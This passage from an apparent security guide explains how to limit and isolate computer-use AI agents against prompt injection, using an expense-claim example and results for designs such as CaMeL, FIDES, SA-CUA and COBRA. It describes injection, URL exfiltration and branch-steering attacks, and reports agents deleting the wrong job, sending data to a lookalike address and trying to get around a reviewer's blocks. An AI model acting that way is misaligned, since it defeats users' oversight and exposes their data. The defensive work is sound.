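
Anthropic's cards make most of the checks above possible because they give rates by surface, with and without safeguards, and usually report both the share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios broken. Writing about the Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat judged that other developers did not break out their results by surface in this way. Publishing the 31.5% and the 90.93% can make Anthropic look worse to a careless reader than a company that published only the zero.

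OpenAI's published results are harder to combine. The Dots test covers the product itself and has large counts, while the rates of 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra are for models facing 15 attempts, and neither kind of result can be converted into the other. The 9.2% rate for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from Gray Swan's testing and appears in a competitor's system card. It applies to the model, so a buyer considering a Google agent would still need a rate for the product, measured with its safeguards enabled and on the surface where it will work.

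Anthropic's injection results don't show how much the safeguards interfere with ordinary tasks. An agent that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless for filing expenses. Each attack success rate is best read alongside the task completion rate, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes correctly with the same safeguards on. Anthropic's browser results don't include a task completion rate for auto mode, so they don't show how many genuine receipts it would block along with the forged ones.

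## Limiting the agent's accounts, credentials and actions

Even an agent that resists nearly every attack will sometimes act on a bad instruction or misread a good one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the resulting harm depends almost entirely on what the agent can read and what it is allowed to do. A user or employer controls both by choosing where the agent runs, which accounts it can use, which sites and applications it can open, and which actions need approval. Fixed limits on the machine, accounts and sites still hold after an attacker has fooled the model. Approval is weaker because it works only if a person or another model notices that something is wrong.

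### Where the agent runs

An agent is safest on a computer with nothing else on it. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends an isolated browser or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). It also recommends turning off browser extensions and access to local files where possible, and withholding the host computer's environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys. A malicious extension in the employee's everyday browser then can't interfere with the agent as it fills in the expense claim. This setup is less convenient, because the agent has no files or sign-ins until the employee supplies them.

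Claude Cowork, which Anthropic is merging into the main Claude app, gives other users something similar. Each session runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that can't reach the user's home or company network. But this isolates only the code that Claude runs. If the employee has connected a mailbox, Claude can still read a stranger's email and act on it through the same connection. Any local file that Claude opens also goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, which some employers won't accept.

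Network restrictions can have gaps too. Cowork's setting for limiting internet access doesn't apply to web search, page fetching or connected tools, including Claude in Chrome. Page fetching has its own limit. If a company restricts the network but leaves the Chrome extension on, the agent can still reach the internet through the extension.

An agent on the user's own desktop has the fewest barriers around it. Anthropic lets users block applications and blocks trading and cryptocurrency ones by default. Claude's control of the screen also varies by application, and the Claude Code documentation lists browsers as view-only and terminals as click-only. The mailbox and the expense system are both web pages, so for this task the employee would gain very little from running the agent on the desktop and would lose the protection of a separate machine.

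### Which accounts the agent can use

Many tasks don't need an account. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, who advises using the browser's logged-out mode for these tasks and reserving logged-in mode for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. Willison praised logged-out mode but objected that logged-in mode leaves security decisions to users, "an unfair burden to place on almost any user".

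The agent needs an account to handle the expense claim, but not necessarily the employee's main one. A second mailbox that receives only receipts has no payslips or password-reset links to steal. An expense system might offer a role that can prepare claims but not submit them. Limits like these are among the strongest available, because the mail provider or the expense system enforces them even when an attacker has completely fooled the agent. However, many services offer only one level of access, and setting up a second account takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

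When an agent needs a password, the user can take over the browser and type it, as in ChatGPT agent. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* reports OpenAI's assurance that the browser doesn't collect or store what the user enters, because the model doesn't need it. It also notes that OpenAI leaves users to weigh the risks of what they share. Taking over protects the password but not the logged-in session, so the user should sign out when the task ends.

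A password manager can fill in the password instead. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome's agent asks the user before signing in through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. The browser must also stop the agent from reading the password field afterwards, which Atlas and Claude for Chrome failed to do in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

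An access token can grant fewer rights than a password, and it can expire. If a token lasts an hour, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. But the agent has to obtain new tokens during long jobs, and an expiry time doesn't stop the agent from misusing a token that is still valid.

Standards for giving agents their own credentials are at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and record what the agent did. Their candidate standards include OAuth, which many services already use to issue access tokens. One of their open questions is how to give an agent only the rights it needs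 when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Limiting rights in this way is much easier for an agent that only files expenses than for a general assistant.

NIST's February draft covers agents inside companies and leaves personal agents for possible later work. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to produce a practical guide, but the draft is mostly questions, so buyers can't yet ask vendors to comply with it.

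### Which sites and applications it can open

An allowlist names the sites or applications an agent may use and blocks everything else. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced controls that let companies restrict the agent to approved websites and desktop applications, and manage uploads and downloads. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes similar site lists for companies, while individual users grant permission site by site. If a user chooses to always allow actions on a site, that permission also applies to later tasks until they revoke it.

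A blocklist is weaker, because the agent can still visit any site that nobody thought to block. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* acknowledges that the categories Anthropic blocks, such as sites with pirated content, probably miss some sites.

Chrome's design sets limits for each task. Parker describes a separate component that selects the relevant sites and divides them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. This component doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't directly cause it to add a site. The agent would not see an advertisement embedded from an unlisted site. But Chrome began with a simpler version with a single list. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini over the next two months, the agent could still read content that a page had embedded from another site.

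Site lists, like the same-origin policy, can't separate good actions from bad ones on the same site. For example, the expense system contains both the claim form and the bank details, so a list that lets the agent reach the form also lets it reach the bank details.

### Checking a link before the agent opens it

Opening a web page also sends data, because the address can contain text. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address containing private data, the attacker can read that data in the website's logs. This can happen in the background, when the agent loads an image or previews a link, so the user may not notice.

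*Silent Egress* (2026) measured leaks through automatic link previews in a local test system. The attacks caused an unintended network request about 89% of the time. Checks of the agent's written answers missed 95% of the successful attacks, so an innocent-looking answer is poor evidence that nothing leaked. Monitoring network traffic revealed the attacks, with no false alarms in the control runs. The 89% rate may not apply to commercial products.

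Restricting the agent to trusted sites only partly solves this, since many legitimate sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public web addresses, compiled without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. An address in the index is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. If the address isn't there, the system has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. Chrome similarly restricts the addresses its model generates to known public ones.

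The check may stop the agent at a legitimate link, because a private page, such as a single claim in an expense system, won't normally be in a public index. It also doesn't show that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions, and it can't stop the agent from sending data out by email. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an outside assessment, calls the check a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible and that OpenAI's own developers may not apply it everywhere.

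### Which actions need approval

OpenAI's guide for developers includes a confirmation policy with three levels. The user must take over to complete the final step of a password change or to get past a browser's security warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, changes who has access, installs software, makes a payment or sends anything in the user's name. For lower-risk steps, such as uploading a file or signing in to a site the user asked to visit, permission in the original request is enough. Only the user's own instructions count as permission, which excludes text the user has pasted from other sources, such as a hotel's email.

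Anthropic goes further in Claude in Chrome and prohibits some actions regardless of what the user has approved, including purchases and permanent deletions. A ban requires no attention from the user, though the user loses the feature. But the ban on completing instructions from emails or web content requires judgment to apply, because following such instructions is often part of the task.

An agent won't always ask for confirmation when it should. In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks and found that it asked in 92% of the cases that needed confirmation, on average. Without safeguards, the model had made 13 mistakes on 100 everyday requests, including five that were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. GPT-6 Astra makes fewer mistakes to begin with,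 so the confirmation policy made little difference to its overall mistake rate in OpenAI's workplace tests.

Operator also had a watch mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email if the user became inactive or left the page. Atlas launched with a similar feature, but when Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

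### Whether people read the requests

Confirmations protect only the users who read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

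The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the practice environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was promoting a mode in which a model reviews the actions instead. But users' own settings are consistent with the result. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

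Willison argues that average users never really learned to avoid computer viruses, and that protection against them has worked better on phones, where the system tightly restricts what software can do.

Some developers respond that people would pay more attention to fewer, better-explained requests. OpenAI's guide advises asking only when the next action is risky, grouping related actions and explaining what could go wrong. Anthropic's figures partly support this. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may be objecting to a plan's quality rather than its safety. The experiment is a more direct test of whether rarer requests help. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so asking less often is not enough. The experiment didn't compare different explanations, so it doesn't show how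 much a clearer one would help.

### A second model as the reviewer

Vendors increasingly use another model to limit an agent's actions. Anthropic made auto mode, which works this way, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and a hostile web page can't address the reviewer directly. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reasons about the flagged ones. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision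 returns to the user.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up some code changes, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

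In an outside test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% without any safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

The 89% figure comes from coding, where the text of a command largely shows what it will do. The reviewer of a computer-use agent may have less to judge, because a click on a screen doesn't show this. A reviewing model barely helped in Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's desktop test, which is closer to this situation. A reviewer that never sees the receipts also can't check that a payment detail came from the right receipt. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in auto mode, whose reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or invented it. Chrome's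 reviewing model would have the same difficulty, because it sees only a description of each proposed action.

Blocking an action helps only if the agent doesn't then try to get around the block. When OpenAI tested how its models reacted to a refusal from Auto-review, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar action, and Astra never did.

### Limits for the expense claim

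The employee can combine several of these limits. The table sets them against the outcomes on the employee's list.

| Limit | Outcomes it removes | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the receipts into a separate folder and leave the mailbox disconnected | Stolen mail and reset links, false messages, deleted mail, new forwarding rules | A forged or misread receipt | The employee has to find the receipts |
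| Use a fresh browser with no extensions, signed in only to the expense system | Actions on other signed-in sites, and interference from extensions in that browser | Anything the account can do in the expense system | An extra sign-in |
| Use an account that can draft claims but not submit them or edit bank details | A false claim that the agent submits, or a payment to changed bank details | Wrong amounts in the draft | The employer has to offer such an account |
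| Allow only the expense system's site | Data sent to other websites | Disclosure inside the expense system, such as in a comment | The agent can't look up an exchange rate |
| Turn off memory | Wrong details carried over from earlier tasks | Mistakes in this month's claim | The employee repeats instructions every month |
| Require approval before submission | None with certainty | The employee approves without reading | An interruption |

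If the agent can use only a receipts folder, a fresh browser and a draft-only account, the worst likely result is a wrong figure in a draft, which the employee can correct before submitting. A reviewing model would add some protection but could not guarantee that any of these outcomes would be prevented. A rogue extension in the employee's everyday browser might still reach a linked desktop agent, so the employee should turn that link off separately.

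Many employers won't offer a draft-only account. The employee then depends much more on the final approval, which has to show the amounts and the bank account that will receive the money.

### How failure shows

An approval request can leave out what the agent is about to act on. If the request is only "Submit the form?", the employee can't tell which claim the agent means, how much it is for or where the money will go. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to state what data the agent will share, who will receive it and why. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent wrongly chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. If the agent had only asked "Cancel your job?", the user would have had no reason to refuse.

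Nothing warns a user that an account is still signed in. After filing the claim, the employee can sign out of the expense system, revoke any permanent permission for the site and pause scheduled jobs that are no longer needed. Cowork's scheduled tasks run even when the user's computer is off, so a forgotten monthly expense job could keep using the access it was granted.

Logs often leave out who asked for an action. Chrome shows the agent's steps in a work log, Claude in Chrome keeps a permission history, and companies can send Cowork's activity to their own monitoring systems. But the expense system may record a click on "Submit" as the employee's own, even if the agent was following an instruction in a hotel's receipt. Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and tie each action to a person's authorization. Until ordinary systems can do this, a company investigating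 a disputed expense claim needs the original request, the content the agent read, the wording of the approval question and a record of who answered it. Under Anthropic's terms, users are responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, so without those records an employee may have to answer for a claim they never asked the agent to make.

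## Keeping untrusted content from the model that acts

Limits on accounts and sites reduce the damage a misled agent can do. Another approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions. Ken Biba of the MITRE Corporation set out the underlying principle for secure computer systems in 1977. Under his integrity rule, a trusted process must not read data that is less trusted than itself. This keeps unreliable information from influencing a process that others depend on, unlike secrecy rules, which keep sensitive information from reaching the wrong people.

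An ordinary computer-use agent breaks this rule whenever it reads a page that strangers can write on. The same model reads the hotel's email and can submit the employee's expense claim, and an indirect prompt injection depends on one model being able to do both.

A model still has to read untrusted content such as receipts, so in 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model takes the user's request and chooses the actions, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools, so it cannot act. An ordinary program passes material between them.

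*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works when a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to someone. The planning model tells the program to fetch the emails, and the program stores them under a name without showing the planning model their text. The quarantined model then summarizes the stored emails, and the program stores the summary under a second name. The planning model then tells the program to send whatever is stored under the second name. An instruction hidden in one of the emails might corrupt the summary, but it can't add a recipient or start another task, because the planning model never reads that instruction.

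### Tracking where each value came from

The two-model pattern protects the agent's choice of actions but not the values used in those actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to message Bob, whose address appears in a group chat. The planning model correctly decides to read the chat, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. But anyone who can post in the chat could supply a false address, and the agent would send the message there.

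CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by attaching a record to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, each value's record lists its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance checks these records and allows or refuses the call. For example, a policy could refuse to send a message to an address that came from a chat where anyone can post.

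FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches similar labels, but its planning model chooses one step at a time. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, it labels the result with the restrictions of both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

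FIDES can then apply two policies. One allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The other lets a message be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. A policy can also treat parts of an action differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting message text from a web search.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, when it had suitable policies. With the policy checks turned off, practical attacks succeeded against every design in the comparison, including FIDES. Protection therefore depends on someone writing good policies as well as on separating the models.

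*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends these checks to companies that can't retrain the models they use, because the checks run outside the model. It also explains what the checks add to a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email can't stop a misled agent from putting private data in a plausible message, but a policy can block the message based on where the data came from.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states that these systems assume the user, the planning model and the tools can all be trusted. Even when the tools can be trusted, the checks have limits. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "every incident ticket must be resolved before the job ends". Their extension checks the whole plan against such rules before the agent acts.

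### What a screen changes

CaMeL and FIDES depend on tools that return data in separate fields, such as an email's sender, subject and body, so that the system can label each one. A screenshot has no such fields. A click also gives a policy little to check, because its effect depends on what it lands on. Injections can reach the planning model if the system trusts the whole screen, but if it trusts none of it, the model has to plan without seeing the screen.

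Isolating the model from untrusted data hinders some tasks much more than others. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is an example, and isolation hinders it little. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, and isolation hinders it a great deal because the agent can't know what to do until it has read the list.

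Researchers have published three main designs for computer use, which differ in how much of the screen the planning model sees.

| Design | What the planning model sees | What decides which content is trusted | How the agent uses hidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL-CUA | Only the user's request | The whole screen counts as untrusted | Answers from the quarantined model select among steps planned in advance |
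| Untrusted content masking | The web page, with marked regions covered | Labels from the site's owner, or a model's guess from the page structure | The planning model receives short answers of a fixed type; the user approves any free text |
| SA-CUA | A black screen, with trusted regions revealed | Rules based on the accessibility tree | Answers stay hidden until the system has checked them against an independent source |

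*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents CaMeL-CUA, in which a planning model writes the complete plan before the agent looks at the screen. The plan therefore has to allow for whatever might be on the screen, such as a browser that is already open or a banner that covers the page. At each step, the quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares that description with the screen expected at that point in the plan, and the result determines the next step.

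These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that never run. But text on the screen can't add actions to the plan, and a person can inspect it before it runs.

The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. For that figure, a task counts as complete if any of five attempts works. On the same 109 tasks, the first attempt succeeded 28% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to a user who wants a claim filed once, correctly.

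Untrusted content masking lets the planning model see more. The site's owner marks the regions that other people can write in, and the software covers them with placeholders such as "user review". The agent can use the rest of the page normally. To learn something from a covered region, it sends the quarantined model a question and specifies an answer type that has no room for an instruction: yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list.

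*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* reports that when site owners mark their pages correctly, agents complete about as many tasks with masking as without it. This result comes from ten purpose-built websites, where masking raised the cost to between 1.05 and 1.84 times that of the unprotected agent. On the strengthened version of WASP, attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against the masked one. But when the researchers mislabeled the issue description that held the injection, the rate rose to 6%, close to the 8% they measured with a simple written warning.

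Few sites mark their pages for this purpose today, so the researchers also asked a language model to find the untrusted regions from the page's structure, with the text removed. On three well-known sites, the model missed between 0% and about 10.5% of the element types that people had marked as untrusted.

### How SA-CUA decides what to reveal

Seip and colleagues reversed the default in SA-CUA, where the screen starts out black and the software uncovers only what a rule identifies as trusted. A missing rule hides something useful from the planning model, but it doesn't expose the model to a stranger's text.

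Under the rules, a region is untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. This definition is deliberately broad and includes even the date on a forum post, because the poster chose when to post.

A language model proposes the rules in advance from the accessibility tree, with every piece of text replaced by its length. It can see that a page has a navigation bar and a list of comments but can't read either, so instructions written on a hostile page don't reach it. The software gives the model a count of the elements each rule would cover, and the model revises its rules. In a final check, the model reads the text to confirm that the operator wrote everything the rule would reveal. It can only delete rules at this stage, so hostile text might cause it to delete a good rule or keep a bad one, but not to add another.

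The agent reuses the rules for every page with the same layout, such as all the posts in a forum. When it reaches a page with an unfamiliar layout, it has new rules made on the spot.

The researchers tested the rules on 160 screens they had labeled by hand, from 18 websites and 13 desktop applications. No untrusted free text remained visible, but untrusted dates, prices and similar short values sometimes did. The design permits this because such values are too limited to carry an instruction. Masking in the usual direction, with labels inferred by the same models, left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text on web pages visible. This is much worse than the masking paper's own result, partly because the two teams defined untrusted content differently and counted different things. Still, it suggests that guessing which parts of a page to hide is risky.

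SA-CUA's cautious rules also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model proposed the rules. The zero result is less general than it looks, because screens from the same site are alike. Rules from one page layout left 4.8% of the untrusted free text visible when applied to a different layout on the same site.

A policy then lets the planning model click and type only in the parts of the screen it can see. The software checks the position of each click, so the model can't get around the rule by supplying coordinates for a button it has been told about but can't see. It can scroll freely, because scrolling is not a consequential action.

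### Checking a value without trusting its source

The planning model can still query the quarantined model about the hidden parts of the screen. Each query specifies the type of answer needed, such as a package name, an email address or a web address, and the software rejects any answer that doesn't fit. SA-CUA stores the answer under a name, marks it as untrusted and, unlike the masking design, hides it from the planning model. The planning model can include the answer in its final report to the user, but it can't use it in a consequential action until the system endorses it.

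Endorsement changes a value's label from untrusted to trusted after an independent check. A component that has not seen the value uses trusted sources to work out what it should be, and ordinary software then compares the expected value with the untrusted one. An attacker can make this comparison fail but can't make an arbitrary value pass.

In the earlier software package example, a user asks the agent to install the Python package that prints colored output in the terminal, and refers it to a forum thread. The thread is blacked out on the planning model's screen. The planning model queries the quarantined model for a package name, and the software stores the answer, "termcolor", where the planning model can't see it. The planning model then uses its existing knowledge to list a few packages that can do this job. The stored name is on the list, so the software marks it as trusted and reveals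 it, and the planning model types the installation command.

If someone had planted a different package name in the thread, it would not have matched the list, and the agent would have tried another check or stopped. Asking a second model whether the name looked right would be less safe, because that model would have to read the attacker's text.

Other values need different sources. The agent takes a colleague's address from the user's contact book. For software from the Ubuntu archive, checking that the name exists there is enough, because only approved maintainers can add packages. That check doesn't work for the Python Package Index, where anyone can register a name. When a command is copied from a page, the software splits it into parts, checks each one, and refuses any part that needs permissions the task doesn't require.

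Endorsement by the model's own knowledge is limited because it works best when the agent hardly needs the page. In the example, the planning model already knew several suitable packages, and the thread only helped it choose one. A package that appeared after the model's training might fail the check even if it were exactly what the user wanted. Contact books and official records are more useful sources because they hold facts the model could not have known.

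A request such as "Follow the instructions on screen" gives the system nothing to check the agent's actions against, because whoever wrote the on-screen text decides the whole task. SA-CUA therefore checks each request before starting the task and returns vague ones to the user. The user has to describe the package but doesn't have to name it.

### What the protection costs

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an unprotected agent, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. Their main tests include 65 tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, in which content the agent needs also contains a harmful step. In another 78 tasks, the attack swaps a value, such as a recipient's address. The attack success rate is the share of tasks on which the attack worked in at least one of three runs, while the completion rate is an average across runs.

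| Measure | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, adapted RedTeamCUA | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Task completion, adapted RedTeamCUA | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attack success, swapped values | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Task completion, swapped values | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Task completion, 36 OSWorld tasks without attacks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Task completion, 99 web tasks without attacks | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

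On the adapted RedTeamCUA tasks, SA-CUA lowered task completion by about nine percentage points and stopped attacks that had worked on nearly half the tasks. That looks like a good tradeoff, but the comparison slightly favors SA-CUA because when it sent the vaguest requests back for clarification, the researchers gave it more specific versions. Judging from the reported rates, this affected 14 of the 65 tasks.

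In tests without attacks, SA-CUA completed about half as many OSWorld tasks as the unprotected agent. It also completed only 50.5% of the 99 web tasks from the masking paper, although masking had preserved nearly all of the agent's usefulness on those sites. Accurate labels from a site's owner therefore matter a lot, because without them SA-CUA hides many of the buttons that the agent needs.

Email was particularly difficult. In the tests with swapped values, SA-CUA completed only 8% of the tasks in the Thunderbird mail program with Qwen3.8-27B, and 36% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks were long, and the agent could see almost none of the senders or subjects in the mailbox. An employee who asked it to collect receipts from an inbox would often get no result.

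SA-CUA also uses more computing. In successful runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, its planning model processed 7.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as the unprotected agent. Storing the repeated parts of the input reduced the cost to 4.2 times that of the unprotected agent. About 73% of the tokens were fixed instructions on how to use the system, and the researchers suggest that training a model to work this way could shorten them.

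They also tested which part of the design stopped the attacks. They removed endorsement and the block on clicks, and showed the quarantined model's answers directly to the planning model. In single runs, attacks then succeeded on 1.5% of the adapted RedTeamCUA tasks and 3.8% of the swapped-value tasks, so masking alone stopped most of these attacks and the other checks dealt with the few that remained. Without those checks, completion rose from 80.0% to 98.5% on the RedTeamCUA tasks but fell on the other sets, because the agent could no longer uncover buttons.

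SA-CUA has two important gaps. It protects integrity but not confidentiality, so it doesn't stop the agent from putting private information in a public post. CaMeL and FIDES can track who may read each value, but SA-CUA does not. It also can't finish a task that depends on a fact with no independent source, such as buying a laptop that meets some condition when only the seller describes the laptop. In one web task that required paying a shop whose account number appeared only in untrusted content, the unprotected agent made the payment but SA-CUA didn't.

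### When a permitted answer steers the plan

A quarantined model can mislead the agent without passing on any instruction. Suppose the agent's plan is to file the expense claim unless the trip has already been claimed. The quarantined model reads the screen and answers yes or no to whether it has. If something on the screen makes it give the wrong answer, the agent files a duplicate claim or fails to file a needed one. The plan allows for both filing and stopping, so checking that the agent followed its plan would not catch the error.

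Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL-CUA guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that the agent performs only actions in its plan, but it doesn't guarantee the security of the data that selects among those actions. They tried to protect that data by comparing the quarantined model's answer with the page's code, and by asking an independent model to confirm that answer. Attacks defeated both checks. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also blocked more ordinary tasks.

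Researchers disagree about whether an agent can safely accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy may accept one, because the data can then influence the agent by only one bit. Seip and colleagues reply that one bit can be enough to send the agent down the wrong branch, and SA-CUA refuses such answers. A short answer limits what an attacker can say, but the harm it can do depends on how the plan uses it. A wrong answer is harmless if it only changes how the agent sorts a list, but not if it determines whether the agent pays an invoice.

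The masking design accepts these answers and has the same weakness. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* examines what an attacker who controlled every answer could do on GitLab. Most of the possible attacks only made tasks fail. Two were security problems, in which the agent worked on the wrong project or gave the wrong person access, and both required the attacker to guess what the user would ask for.

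*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) presents COBRA, a defense that limits what the agent can do in each branch of its plan, since an attacker may influence which branch it takes. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planning model writes the plan and lists the permitted sites, operations and values for every branch. In the expense claim example, the branch that files the claim could permit only one submission form and one bank account. A branch's permissions end when the agent leaves it.

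COBRA checks the web request that a click produces, rather than trying to interpret the click itself. The request includes a destination and usually the values being sent. COBRA does the same for calls to connected tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other programs.

The researchers built a benchmark of branch steering and similar attacks. On the 74 attacks that all the systems could face, the attacker succeeded 90.5% of the time against an unprotected agent, 87.8% against CaMeL-CUA and 0% against COBRA. COBRA blocked legitimate work in four of the 138 attack-free runs. The same team designed COBRA and the benchmark, so outside tests would be useful. Even so, the 87.8% is striking, because attacks on CaMeL-CUA never succeeded in Seip and colleagues' tests. CaMeL-CUA's guarantee held in both sets of tests, but it doesn't cover this kind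 of attack.

Without an approved list of a site's operations, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In a test on WASP, all 14 attacks that misused a site the agent was allowed to visit succeeded when COBRA had no such list, and none succeeded when it had one. Few sites publish these lists, and someone has to update them when a site changes.

The limits can also be wrong. When the researchers checked 30 sets of limits by hand, 28 were right, one blocked something the user had authorized, and one allowed something the user had not authorized. If the request leaves out an important value, COBRA asks for it before starting. This worked in 10 of 11 harmless test runs when a simulated user supplied the value. When the user told the agent to use the record on file, it stopped safely in all 11 runs without completing the task.

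Some actions bypass COBRA's checks. A desktop mail program may send messages by another route, and an application can change local files without contacting the web. COBRA also can't evaluate the wording of a comment, or enforce a price limit if the shop's request contains only item numbers. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles and up to five attempts at each task, it completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks, compared with 51.0% for the same model without protection.

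### Guarantees and trained resistance

Instead of keeping untrusted content from the model, developers can let it see the whole screen and train it to resist attacks. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder cases on two Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and finished all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed two cases, both times by sending a confidential sales report to an address that resembled a colleague's.

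Ten cases are too few to show that Opus 5 would always perform this well, though if it did, few people would accept SA-CUA's drawbacks. A model that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all ten. The attacks were also static, and nobody had adapted them to Opus 5. In Anthropic's coding tests, a stronger attacker succeeded against the same model in every scenario.

Isolation has an advantage here, because better wording doesn't help an attacker whose text the planning model never reads. But the attacks on SA-CUA were static too, so the case for it rests more on its design than on the zeros in the table. The design assumes that the rules label each screen correctly, the approved sites are trustworthy, and the reference sources are accurate. An attacker could look for ways to break these assumptions. SA-CUA treats GitHub as a reference even though anyone can publish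 there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible.

The two approaches can be combined by using a model trained to resist attacks as the planning model, which would help if a labeling mistake let hostile text through. For now, isolation suits narrow jobs where the important values come from a source the user already trusts and where stopping is better than guessing. A general assistant that has to read and answer email would lose too much functionality under isolation.

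The expense claim is somewhere in between. The employee's bank account is in the employer's records, so an isolated agent could make sure the money goes to the right person. It could also check a hotel bill against the company card statement, if the employee has approved the statement as a source. For a taxi fare paid in cash, the receipt is the only evidence, so the employee has to check it.

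## Setting up a small and safe test

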